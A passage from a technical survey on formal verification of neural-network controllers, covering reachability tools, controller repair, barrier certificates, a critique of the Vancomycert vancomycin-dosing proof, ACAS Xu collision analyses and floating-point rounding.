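These times can't be compared with those from the 2026 competition, because Akinwande and colleagues replaced the plants' continuous motion with discrete steps. They also had to modify CROWN-Reach and immrax to handle these steps. CROWN-Reach failed on their version of cruise control, though it proved the original in under 3 seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the original quadrotor problem, which no tool solved in discrete time.

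### Verdicts that depend on the plant model

Some verdicts also reversed with the change to discrete steps. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved in ARCH-COMP that the single pendulum enters its target range in time and stays there, and that the spring-mounted cart reaches its target under two other controllers. Akinwande and colleagues list all three properties as false for the discrete versions. The controllers are the same, so the discretization is the most likely cause.

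They used the forward Euler method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. For a frictionless spring with a period of 2π seconds, a step of h seconds multiplies the amplitude of the oscillation by √(1 + h²). With half-second steps, the computed amplitude grows by about 12% per step, although the true amplitude is constant.

The timing of the controller can matter as much. immrax treats the network as if it responded continuously, whereas the competition's pendulum controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Under immrax's assumption, the pendulum misses its target range. (immrax's result for attitude control is unclear, since the results table marks it as a violation while the text says that immrax verified it.)

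In an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after most advisories. The tools modeled only one fixed choice per step, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the controller safe with the middle choice and found a violation with the other. A proof for the middle choice alone doesn't cover a pilot who responds more slowly or more sharply.

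Other plants are even further from real machines. The "airplane" has a mass of 1 and gravity of 1, and the controller sets the total force on it directly, with no separate model of the air. In the cruise control problem, the lead car brakes with a single commanded deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, though a real driver can brake much harder. The proof covers only 5 seconds, and the lead car is still slowing down when it ends.

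Because every tool faces the same simplifications, the competitions still show which tools can handle a given kind of problem and roughly how quickly. They don't test whether the plant's equations match a physical machine, so a tool could prove every property in the suite without showing that a real quadrotor or car is safe.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A counterexample shows that the controller can fail, but the action just before the failure may not be the one to change. If a car approaches an obstacle too fast to stop in time, the mistake happened several steps earlier. Retraining on the counterexample can fix the mistake, but may also change decisions that were correct.

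In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the failed reachability analysis to find where to repair the controller. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that choose one action for each cell of the state space, as in Trainify. It computes reachable sets forwards until one can become unsafe, then looks for another action that avoids the danger. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, then goes back another step and looks for one that does so for three, and so on. A solver combines the resulting requirements into one action per cell, trying to stay close to the original controller, and the analysis resumes from the earliest step that the change affects.

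Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller that ReachECO returns as repaired is safe on the environment model, either up to a time limit or for all time. The method can also end with "unknown". Their controllers are networks of small lookup tables that convert exactly into digital circuits, so ReachECO repairs a controller by adding a circuit that changes its output only in the selected cells.

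ReachECO repaired all five controllers trained for a cruise control problem, with proofs of safety over unlimited time. When given in advance the states from which a crash is unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's actions. Retraining on the verifier's counterexamples until the proof succeeded took 25 seconds and changed 97%. The same retraining approach with ReLU networks and a different verifier took about half an hour and changed 48%. This last result partly reflects the type of controller, since controllers with one fixed action per cell of the state space are much easier to verify.

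Such advance knowledge is rarely available. When given only the definition of a collision and full braking as the sole alternative action, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed about 13% of the actions. Another 200,000 training steps with a method called STLGym did not make any of the original controllers fully safe, even in simulation.

ReachECO also repaired three controllers for the docking spacecraft and certified them until docking. None of them is the ARCH-COMP network, so that problem is still open, but the result suggests that choosing a controller that is easy to verify can help more than a better verifier. The method has only been tried on systems with few state variables, and its certificates depend on the correctness of bounds on the plant's motion that Kresse and colleagues derived separately for each benchmark. They used generative AI to help with the first versions and say they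 reviewed all such work.

In one test, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle. The original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never entered several of the repaired cells, so Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the repair removed a rare fault or only a false alarm. If it was a false alarm, the repair would have done little harm because it changed so few cells.

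## Machine-checked proofs that hold for unlimited time

A reachability tool follows the closed loop step by step, so its proof usually holds only up to the last step it computes. For a proof that holds for unlimited time, a person or a program usually proposes a set of states and then proves that the closed loop never leaves it.

### Proof by invariant

The levels {1, 2, 3} played this role for the tank. In general, a set I proves the closed loop safe if it meets three conditions:

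- Every allowed starting state is in I.
- If x is in I, then the next state f(x, c(x), w) is in I for every allowed disturbance w.
- No state in I is unsafe.

The rest of the proof is by induction. The state x(0) is in I, and whenever x(t) is in I, so is x(t+1). Every later state is therefore in I, and none of them is unsafe. The verifier only has to examine a single step, so over-approximation doesn't build up over time. The proposed set can come from any source, because a bad guess fails the check.

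Finding an invariant is the hard part, because the set of all safe states is rarely one. Suppose a car follows another that drives at a constant speed, with a gap d between them that closes at speed v. The requirement is d > 0, but a car 1 metre behind and closing at 10 metres per second meets it and crashes a moment later. If the car can brake at rate B, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) metres before the two speeds match. The invariant therefore has to be stronger than the requirement: d > v²/(2B). With B = 5 metres per second squared and v = 10 metres per second, the gap must be more than 10 metres.

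Long proofs written by hand tend to contain mistakes. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic.

### Barrier certificates

A system that changes continuously has no next step to check. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state, and the proof looks at how this number changes. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use these conditions:

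- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the value of B is falling: ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0.

Here f(x) is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇B(x) is the slope of B in each direction. A run starts with B at or below zero, and B would have to rise through zero for the run to become unsafe. The third condition rules this out.

For example, suppose a pump fills a tank at 3 − x units per hour when the level x is at most 3, and demand is between 0 and 1 unit per hour. If the tank starts at level 2, the barrier certificate B(x) = 1 − x proves that it never runs dry. B is 1 when the tank is dry and −1 at the start. At level 1, where B is zero, the pump delivers 2 units per hour and demand is at most 1, so the level rises and B falls.

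The third condition requires "less than zero" rather than "at most zero" because the weaker condition would accept some unsafe systems. For example, if x grows at a constant rate of 1 and B(x) = x³, the rate of change of B is zero at x = 0, yet B still passes from negative to positive.

A learned barrier certificate is a neural network trained to meet the conditions. The usual method is a loop of training on samples and checking for violations, like the one in *Neural Abstractions*. Kranzlmüller and colleagues put the verifier's bounds into the training penalty instead, which is the sum of three parts:

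- max(0, ε − the lower bound on B over the unsafe states)
- max(0, the upper bound on B over the starting states)
- max(0, ε + the upper bound on the rate of change of B), added up over pieces that together cover all states where B = 0

Here ε is a small positive number. Because the bounds hold for whole sets of states, a penalty of zero is itself a proof. The third part takes the most work because the states where B = 0 are unknown and change with every training update. The program repeatedly splits the state space and discards each piece on which B can't be zero. This method trains only the certificate, and the system's equations stay fixed.

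Li and colleagues describe a version that doesn't require locating the boundary. They reverse the sign and call the function h, so that the safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0. At all of these states, h must satisfy

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −α·h(x)

for some constant α > 0. The value of h may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. A run that starts with h above zero keeps it at or above h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. The verifier α,β-CROWN accepts only box-shaped regions, so it takes a box around the safe set and proves that each state in it either has h(x) < 0 or satisfies the inequality.

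A control barrier function is a weaker certificate. It requires only that some available action satisfies the inequality in each safe state, which proves that a safe action exists but not that the trained controller will choose it.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

When the search for a certificate fails, the fault may lie in the controller. Several recent methods therefore train the controller and the certificate together, which lets them adjust the controller until a proof succeeds.

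*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs of this kind for systems with continuous random noise. Its certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least β in every unsafe state. Outside the goal and the unsafe states, the expected value of V must fall. The system then reaches its goal before any unsafe state with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β, with no time limit, so β = 20 gives a bound of 95%. The bound holds because the average of V starts at 1 or less and never rises, and a probability above 1 in 20 of V reaching 20 would push that average above 1.

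The training program divides the state space into cells, bounds each condition on each cell and adds up the possible violations. Once the total is zero, the controller and its certificate are proven to satisfy the conditions. To limit the number of cells, the program splits only those with the worst violations and later merges neighbours. Even so, Kong and colleagues put the practical limit at around five state variables.

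A second method, for larger systems with ten or more variables, trains a certificate on randomly sampled states. It guarantees with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except on a small set of states. This is much weaker than a guarantee for every state, because a run can pass through the exceptional states, and then the bound on the probability of success no longer follows.

Training against a verifier's bounds can also speed up the later proof. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

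In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under eleven minutes. Their certificate is a learned measure of distance under which any two runs get about 10% closer each second. To prove this, the program must check a ten-by-ten matrix whose 100 entries can each lie anywhere in an interval. Trying every combination of extreme values would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, but a theorem from 1994 reduces this to 1,024 (2¹⁰).

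However, a run can leave the region where the certificate holds. Some simulated runs did so before coming back, and the certificate doesn't cover them while they are outside. Harapanahalli and colleagues do prove that a run starting close enough to a planned path stays close to it forever, provided that the path keeps well inside the region. The region allows the quadrotor to tilt by at most 0.39 radians, and the learned distance can differ from ordinary distance by a factor of up to √50, or about 7. The simplest bounds in the paper therefore limit the starting error to 0.39/7, or about 0.056, which is under 6 centimetres if all of it is in the position. The region is 20 metres wide. The exact learned distance may allow larger errors, but it's hard to compute. The controller also has no limit on its outputs, so it could command more than real motors can deliver.

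### From a control envelope to a network property

Control theorists have already proved many invariants by hand, so an engineer doesn't always have to search for a new one. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that applies such proofs to neural networks.

Differential dynamic logic is a language for programs that mix computation with differential equations, together with rules for proving statements about them. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of program α. For the two cars, the statement to prove is roughly

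start → [(control; drive for at most T seconds)*] d > 0

The star means "repeat any number of times", so the statement covers a trip of any length. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks proofs of such statements.

The "control" part doesn't have to be a particular controller. It can be a control envelope, which lists the actions allowed in each state, and the proof then covers every controller that keeps to the list. In a simple envelope for the car, full braking is always allowed, because it keeps d − v²/(2B) constant while the gap is closing. Any other acceleration a is allowed if the car could still brake in time after T seconds of it:

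d − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B)

For example, suppose T is 1 second, B is 5 metres per second squared, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the gap is 25 metres. If the car coasts for one second, it has 15 metres left and needs 10 to brake, so the envelope allows coasting. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for that second, it has 14 metres left but needs 14.4, so the envelope rules out accelerating.

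The remaining step is to show that the network always picks an allowed action. The tool ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. VerSAILLE then uses a network verifier to prove that the network's output satisfies this formula for every state in the invariant. This open-loop property does not involve differential equations or time. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier confirms the property, the closed loop with the network is safe for unlimited time.

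Most network verifiers can't process the formula, though, because they require linear inequalities in a standard form. The formula contains squares and products of variables, and it combines many conditions with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, Mosaic, which encloses each curved boundary between straight ones and splits the formula into pieces that an ordinary verifier can handle. The straight boundaries can cause false alarms, so Mosaic rechecks each region the verifier flags with an exact solver. A ReLU network is linear within such a region, so this check involves only the network's few inputs, not its neurons.

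For cruise control networks, the whole analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified, for aircraft collision avoidance, had 270 neurons.

The method needs an envelope that has already been proved safe. If that envelope is stricter than necessary, a safe network can fail the check. The proof also holds only under the envelope's model of the environment. In the cruise control example, the car in front never changes speed, so the proof covers drives of any length but none in which that car brakes.

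### A neural controller for vancomycin

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) splits a proof in a similar way for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. Every 12 hours, the network computes a dose from the drug concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 neurons. The property to be proved is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

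The environment model treats the body as one well-mixed volume V. After a patient swallows a dose D, the concentration t hours later is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. The concentration rises to a single peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

In an example with made-up numbers, kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour, V = 50 litres and C_safe = 20 milligrams per litre. A dose of 1,000 milligrams adds 15.5 milligrams per litre at its peak, after 2.6 hours, and 6.7 milligrams per litre are left after 12 hours.

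Write K for the peak concentration per milligram of drug (0.0155 in the example), and f(c) for the dose that the network chooses at concentration c. The condition on each dose is

c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c from 0 to C_safe.

In the example, the network may order up to 1,292 milligrams when the blood contains no drug, and up to 646 milligrams when the concentration is 10.

The proof that this is enough goes by induction over the doses:

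1. The first dose meets the condition, so the concentration stays within the limit until the second is due.
2. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until some later dose is due, and is now c. The theorem requires the time between doses to be at least the time to the peak. All earlier doses are therefore past their peaks, and together they contribute at most c from now on.
3. The new dose adds at most K·f(c). The total is at most c + K·f(c), which is within the limit, and the same argument applies to the next dose.

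The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the drug from earlier doses that the body eliminates while the concentration from the new dose is rising. In the example, if the network always gives the largest allowed dose, the second dose is 733 milligrams and the concentration then peaks at about 18, not 20.

For a given patient K is a constant, so the condition is linear in c and f(c). This allows the proof to be split between two tools. Marabou, a network verifier that succeeded Reluplex, checks that the trained network meets the condition for all allowed inputs. The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks the induction, which holds for any dosing rule that meets the condition, so the Rocq proof doesn't involve the network's neurons. Sirman and colleagues write the requirement once in the specification language Vehicle, which produces both the queries for Marabou and the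 statements for Rocq.

The Rocq theorem covers all values of kₐ, kₑ and V that meet its assumptions. But Marabou needs specific numbers, so its part has to run again for every new set of patient constants.

Kresse and colleagues used reachability analysis to certify cruise controllers for unlimited time, and the ranges that linear bounds gave for the tank stopped growing after two steps. Sirman and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that closed-loop reachability tools can't provide such guarantees, because their errors compound. But a proof assistant can handle all patients' constants at once, which reachability tools can't.

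### Drug that the formula leaves out

The theorem allows a patient to start treatment with a drug concentration of up to C_safe already in the blood. But the total concentration, as printed, is a sum over only the doses the controller has given. The starting concentration affects the choice of the first dose and is then left out of the calculation. The Rocq code printed in the paper builds its list of doses the same way.

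If a patient in the example starts at 20 milligrams per litre, the first dose has to be zero. After 12 hours, 6.0 milligrams per litre of the original drug are left, but the printed sum is zero because the controller hasn't given any drug yet.

| | Network receives the measured concentration | Network receives the printed sum |
|---|---|---|
| Input to network after 12 hours | 6.0 | 0 |
| Largest allowed second dose | 903 mg | 1,292 mg |
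| Actual concentration 2.6 hours later | 18.6 | 24.7 |

In the right-hand column, the patient's drug level ends up almost a quarter above the limit. The theorem is still true because its formula includes only the 20 milligrams per litre from the second dose, rather than all the drug in the patient's blood.

A simple fix is to add c·e^(−kₑt) to the sum to account for the drug already in the body when treatment starts. The induction still works because this term only decreases. This fix assumes that the patient isn't still absorbing a dose swallowed shortly before treatment. A controller that reads the real concentration would behave as in the left-hand column, so the fault is in the statement, not the dosing condition.

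Sirman and colleagues also call their sum an over-approximation, arguing that the body eliminates the drug faster at higher total concentrations. But elimination in their model is proportional to concentration, so the contributions of separate doses add up exactly, and the sum has no safety margin to make up for the missing drug.

### Pills and infusions

The equation describes a drug that is swallowed and absorbed through the gut. The gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so hospitals normally give it into a vein for severe infections and use swallowed vancomycin mainly for infections inside the gut. The proof therefore covers a way of giving the drug that doesn't suit the intended patients.

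The difference matters for the limit. In the example, the oral model allows a first dose of 1,292 milligrams. If a nurse gives this dose as a two-hour infusion, the concentration reaches 23.4 milligrams per litre.

Here too, the proof method still works if the theorem's condition is changed. An infusion of D milligrams adds at most D/V to the concentration, so the condition could be changed to c + f(c)/V ≤ C_safe. This condition is still linear, and the induction holds as long as each infusion ends before the next dose is due. The largest first dose in the example drops to 1,000 milligrams.

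### Other gaps between the theorem and a patient

Marabou checked the network for temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. The proof covers unlimited time only if the patient never leaves these ranges. Treatment is supposed to bring the count down, and many healthy adults have counts below 7,500, so a recovering patient could easily leave the verified range. The proof doesn't limit the dose outside that range. The simulation that produced the training data never had this problem because it clipped both values to fixed limits.

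The volume V is also fixed. The simulation adjusted it to each patient's age and weight, but doing so in the verified condition would make it nonlinear. Each run of Marabou therefore uses a single V for weights from 50 to 100 kilograms. If the true volume is 40 litres instead of 50, every concentration is 25% higher than the model predicts.

The paper's main text also contains a sign error. Marabou can't compute with the exact exponentials, so the specification replaces them with upper and lower bounds, and which bound is safe depends on the signs of two factors in the equation. When kₑ is smaller than kₐ, both factors are positive, but the main text treats them as negative and so uses the wrong bounds, which would make the calculated peak slightly too low. The appendix uses the right bounds, but its list of parameters names one bound twice and omits another, so it can't be exactly the file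 that Vehicle processed. If the formal files are correct, errors like these in the paper don't affect the proof. But Rocq only checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, so it can't detect that a quantity named "total concentration" leaves out some of the drug.

Another complication is that Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. It proves a property by searching for a violation, so proving that the total is at most C_safe would mean searching for a total above C_safe, which is a strict inequality. Sirman and colleagues therefore require the total to be strictly below C_safe, so that a violation is a total of at least C_safe. This requirement is impossible to meet when c already equals C_safe, so they apply it only up to 99% of the limit. Above that, they require the dose to be smaller than a tiny amount that counts as zero. A real pump would have to give nothing when the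 network orders such a dose.

Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that the chain from Marabou to Rocq isn't fully machine-checked. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, a statement taken without proof, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the theorem. They suggest that Vehicle could move toward the approach of SMTCoq, a tool that already lets Rocq replay the reasoning of some other solvers step by step. VerSAILLE's theorem similarly assumes that the network verifier is sound.

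They are also open about the network itself. It learned from 50 simulated patients over 24 simulated days, with doses chosen by a handwritten rule, which makes about 2,400 examples. Nobody has evaluated how well it treats infections, since its purpose was to show that the method works. The safety theorem gives no help here, because a network that never orders any drug satisfies it perfectly. A minimum concentration C_min would need its own condition, such as

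e^(−12kₑ)·c + C(f(c), 12) ≥ C_min

for kₐ larger than kₑ. The left side is a lower bound on what remains when the next dose is due. It is also linear in c and f(c), so Marabou could check it in the same way.

Verifying the network may not be necessary for the upper limit, because a single line of code could cap each dose at (C_safe − c)/K. The capped controller would meet the condition whatever the network outputs, so the Rocq half of the proof would be enough and nobody would have to trust Marabou. Verifying the network in advance seems more useful for a car, where a monitor that overrules the network may have to brake hard in traffic.

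## Experiments that found faults in verified controllers

The neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are among the most frequently analysed learned controllers. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks with Reluplex in 2017. In 2022, researchers using a different method found encounters in which the networks turn an aircraft into the path of another. Both results are correct because the researchers investigated different questions.

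### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process with uncertain measurements, and computed a score for each possible advisory at every point of a grid. The grid's seven variables are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories: turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary.

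The grid has 120 million points with five scores each. It takes up over 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted a version under 120 megabytes for older certified aircraft computers. They trained a network to reproduce the scores, and it needed 2.4 megabytes.

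The two best advisories often have similar scores, so a small error in reproducing the scores can swap their order. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. This raised the share of turn advisories that matched the table from 72–74% to 90–94%. The fully trained network still chose a different advisory at 2% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million of them. The network was also 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

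A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the probability was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. That is a difference of about 21 encounters in 10 million, which could be chance, so the networks did about as well as the table in these simulations. (The simulated networks had 45 neurons per layer and the ones that Katz and colleagues verified had 50, so the rates may not carry over exactly.)

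### What the 2017 proofs covered

The best-known result from 2017 is that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. But the property covers only cases where the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder flies at 960 or faster. The gap therefore shrinks by about 1,940 feet or more every second. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they come within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, the strongest turn moves the ownship about 12 feet sideways, so the guaranteed alert comes too late to help.

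Other properties covered larger regions. For a distant and much slower intruder, Reluplex proved that the "clear of conflict" score stays within a fixed limit for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took four and a half days of computing in total.

Some properties turned out to be false. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score of the five advisories, but it can in 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. That may be reasonable, but dropping the requirement after it failed shows that it wasn't a firm one. Another counterexample showed that one network disagreed with the lookup table when the vertical separation was large. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address this.

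### Searching backwards from a collision

None of these properties is about collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop avoids collisions for every speed and direction in the operating range. To favour the networks, they assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

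Their method goes as follows:

1. Change the controller so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before it runs the network. The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees.
2. Divide all near-collision states into cells.
3. For each cell and each possible last advisory, compute the exact set of states one second earlier.
4. Run the networks on every grid point in that set, and keep only the points where they really give that advisory.
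5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no states remain, which proves the cell safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

Working backwards from near-collisions reduces the number of cases. Four 500-foot squares cover the near-collision zone, while covering the circle on which encounters begin, which has a circumference of about 380,000 feet, would take about 760. Once all the speeds, headings and previous advisories are included, the method still has to trace back 1,267,200 cells.

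A violation found this way applies only to the controller that rounds. Bak and Tran therefore replay it with the original networks, and if the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and search again. For the full operating range, the coarsest grid was enough, and the search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which a near collision also occurred with the original networks.

In the most worrying example, the intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's straight path. The network then advises a turn back into that path, creating a conflict that would not have occurred without the system. Average collision rates can hide such cases, since a controller that prevents many collisions and causes a few still lowers the average rate.

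In another encounter, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran attribute the collision to the ownship's low speed and suggest extending the system's range, but low speed can't be the whole explanation. Even at the minimum speed of 100 feet per second, a strong turn moves the ownship 500 feet sideways in about 14 seconds, while the fastest intruder takes over 45 seconds to arrive from the edge of the system's range. A better sequence of turns should therefore have avoided the collision. Bak and Tran also suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory, which is consistent with the sequence of turns being at fault.

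In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the angle that describes the intruder's position jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. An engineer could remove this fault by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which don't jump.

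### Where the closed loop is safe

Restricting the speeds made some proofs possible.

| Speeds in feet per second | Controller with rounding | Original networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full range (ownship 100 to 1,200, intruder 0 to 1,200) | unsafe | near collisions found |
| Ownship 1,000 to 1,200, any intruder | proved safe in 32 minutes | not proved |
| Ownship 950 to 1,000, any intruder | unsafe | near collision found at 964 |
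| Ownship exactly 200, intruder exactly 185 | proved safe in 61 seconds | not proved |

The last row shows that a proof for one pair of speeds gives little assurance about the whole range. The second row covers all intruder speeds, but 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast.

The proofs also check for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide near-collision zone in less than half a second, so they can enter and leave it between checks. This gap is probably small, because a check would usually find them inside the zone if the same encounter started a fraction of a second later. Bak and Tran say standard methods could close the gap.

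To rely on these proofs, an operator could install the rounding step on the aircraft. The controller would then behave exactly like a large lookup table, which the networks were supposed to replace. It would still need only a few megabytes, because the network would compute each entry as needed.

Random simulation finds some of the faults that the backward search found, but not the more unusual ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations in which the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a near collision. In another 150 million, the aircraft also approached each other vertically, and the rate was about one in 21 million. Nearly all the failures at equal altitude involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. No simulated failure in either set had an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward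 search found one at 964.

### Why the proofs and the collisions are consistent

An open-loop property limits the network's output at one moment. The 159-second encounter contains about 159 such moments, and the property that matters depends on the whole sequence. In the encounter with the immediate turn, the network issued an alert, which is all that the best-known 2017 property requires. That property doesn't restrict which way the ownship turns or what the network advises a second later.

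The regions covered by the properties also hardly overlap with those where the simulated failures occurred. The 2017 property about an intruder straight ahead applies only at ownship speeds of at least 980 feet per second, while the ownships in the simulated failures were slow. In the chase, the intruder is behind the ownship. Even if Katz and colleagues had proved all their properties for every network, these encounters would have ended the same way.

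Proving more open-loop properties helps only if someone knows which properties together guarantee safety. VerSAILLE derives these properties from a control envelope that is already known to be safe. Teuber and colleagues applied it to a related set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons and covers one possible previous advisory. The analysis covered intruders in level flight and times from 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near collision.

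| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | none |
| Do not descend | safe | none | none |
| Descend, at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb, at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 0.36 |
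| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is climbing on the system's advice when the network instead advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. Six seconds later, the aircraft have a near collision. Even the two safe networks failed when Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend. The "safe" results also don't cover the "clear of conflict" advisory, because the envelope has no condition for it.

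The number of regions doesn't measure how often the networks fail, because each region is one linear piece of the network and can be tiny. VerSAILLE also checks every state from which a safe action still exists, including states that the networks' earlier advice might have avoided. Bak and Tran's encounters are stronger evidence in this respect, because each starts at long range and follows the networks to the near collision.

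Neither set of faults is evidence against a system in service. Bak and Tran studied what their title calls an early prototype. Researchers take vertical networks of this kind from *VerticalCAS*, a public collection that follows a logic *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes as only loosely modelled on the aircraft system.

*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, describes a third closed-loop analysis, which runs forwards in time. It combines the network verifier nnenum with Verse, a program that computes reachable sets for several moving vehicles. At each one-second step, nnenum determines which advisories the ACAS Xu network can give for the current set of states, and Verse computes where the ownship can go under each advisory.

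They analysed two encounters, in which the ownship started anywhere on a line 2,000 feet long. In the first, with speeds of 148 and 579 feet per second, none of the reachable sets touched the intruder's path. In the second, with speeds of 690 and 1,147 feet per second, about half did. This evidence is weaker than Bak and Tran's. Two paths can cross without the aircraft being there at the same time, so the second encounter may contain fewer conflicts than this result suggests. The first encounter isn't strictly proven safe either, because Verse uses simulations to estimate how quickly neighbouring runs drift apart, and these estimates are correct only with high probability.

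### Proofs over real numbers and computers that round

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after nearly every operation. Suppose the program controlling a tank's pump adds 100,000,000 to its output and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic, this changes nothing. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, so 100,000,002 is rounded to 100,000,000. A command to add 2 units becomes a command to add none, and the tank runs dry even though the proof is correct for real numbers.

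Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's operations and change their output accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Training is unlikely to produce such a network, but an attacker could build one. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different rounded sum, so a network can behave differently on two machines that both run it correctly.

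The problem can also occur in unmodified networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a way to search for inputs that violate a property a complete verifier has reported as proved. For CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, the attack has to change the network as well. The attacks are on image networks, which have so many inputs that tiny changes can add up. A controller with five inputs is probably much harder to attack this way, but its advisories can still flip where two scores are almost equal.

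Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extended VerSAILLE to cover rounding. They start with the control envelope, because some envelopes fail under any error at all. In their example, a robot drives towards a wall and can't reverse. It may choose any speed v that keeps it from reaching the wall within one control cycle of T seconds:

p − T·v ≥ 0,

where p is the distance to the wall. In exact arithmetic, the robot never hits the wall. But suppose it stands 10 centimetres away and commands a speed of zero, and a small error makes it creep forward at 1 millimetre per second. After 100 seconds it touches the wall, and stopping earlier would only have delayed this.

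The remedy is to let the robot reverse and to leave a margin for the largest possible error δ:

p − T·(v + δ) ≥ 0

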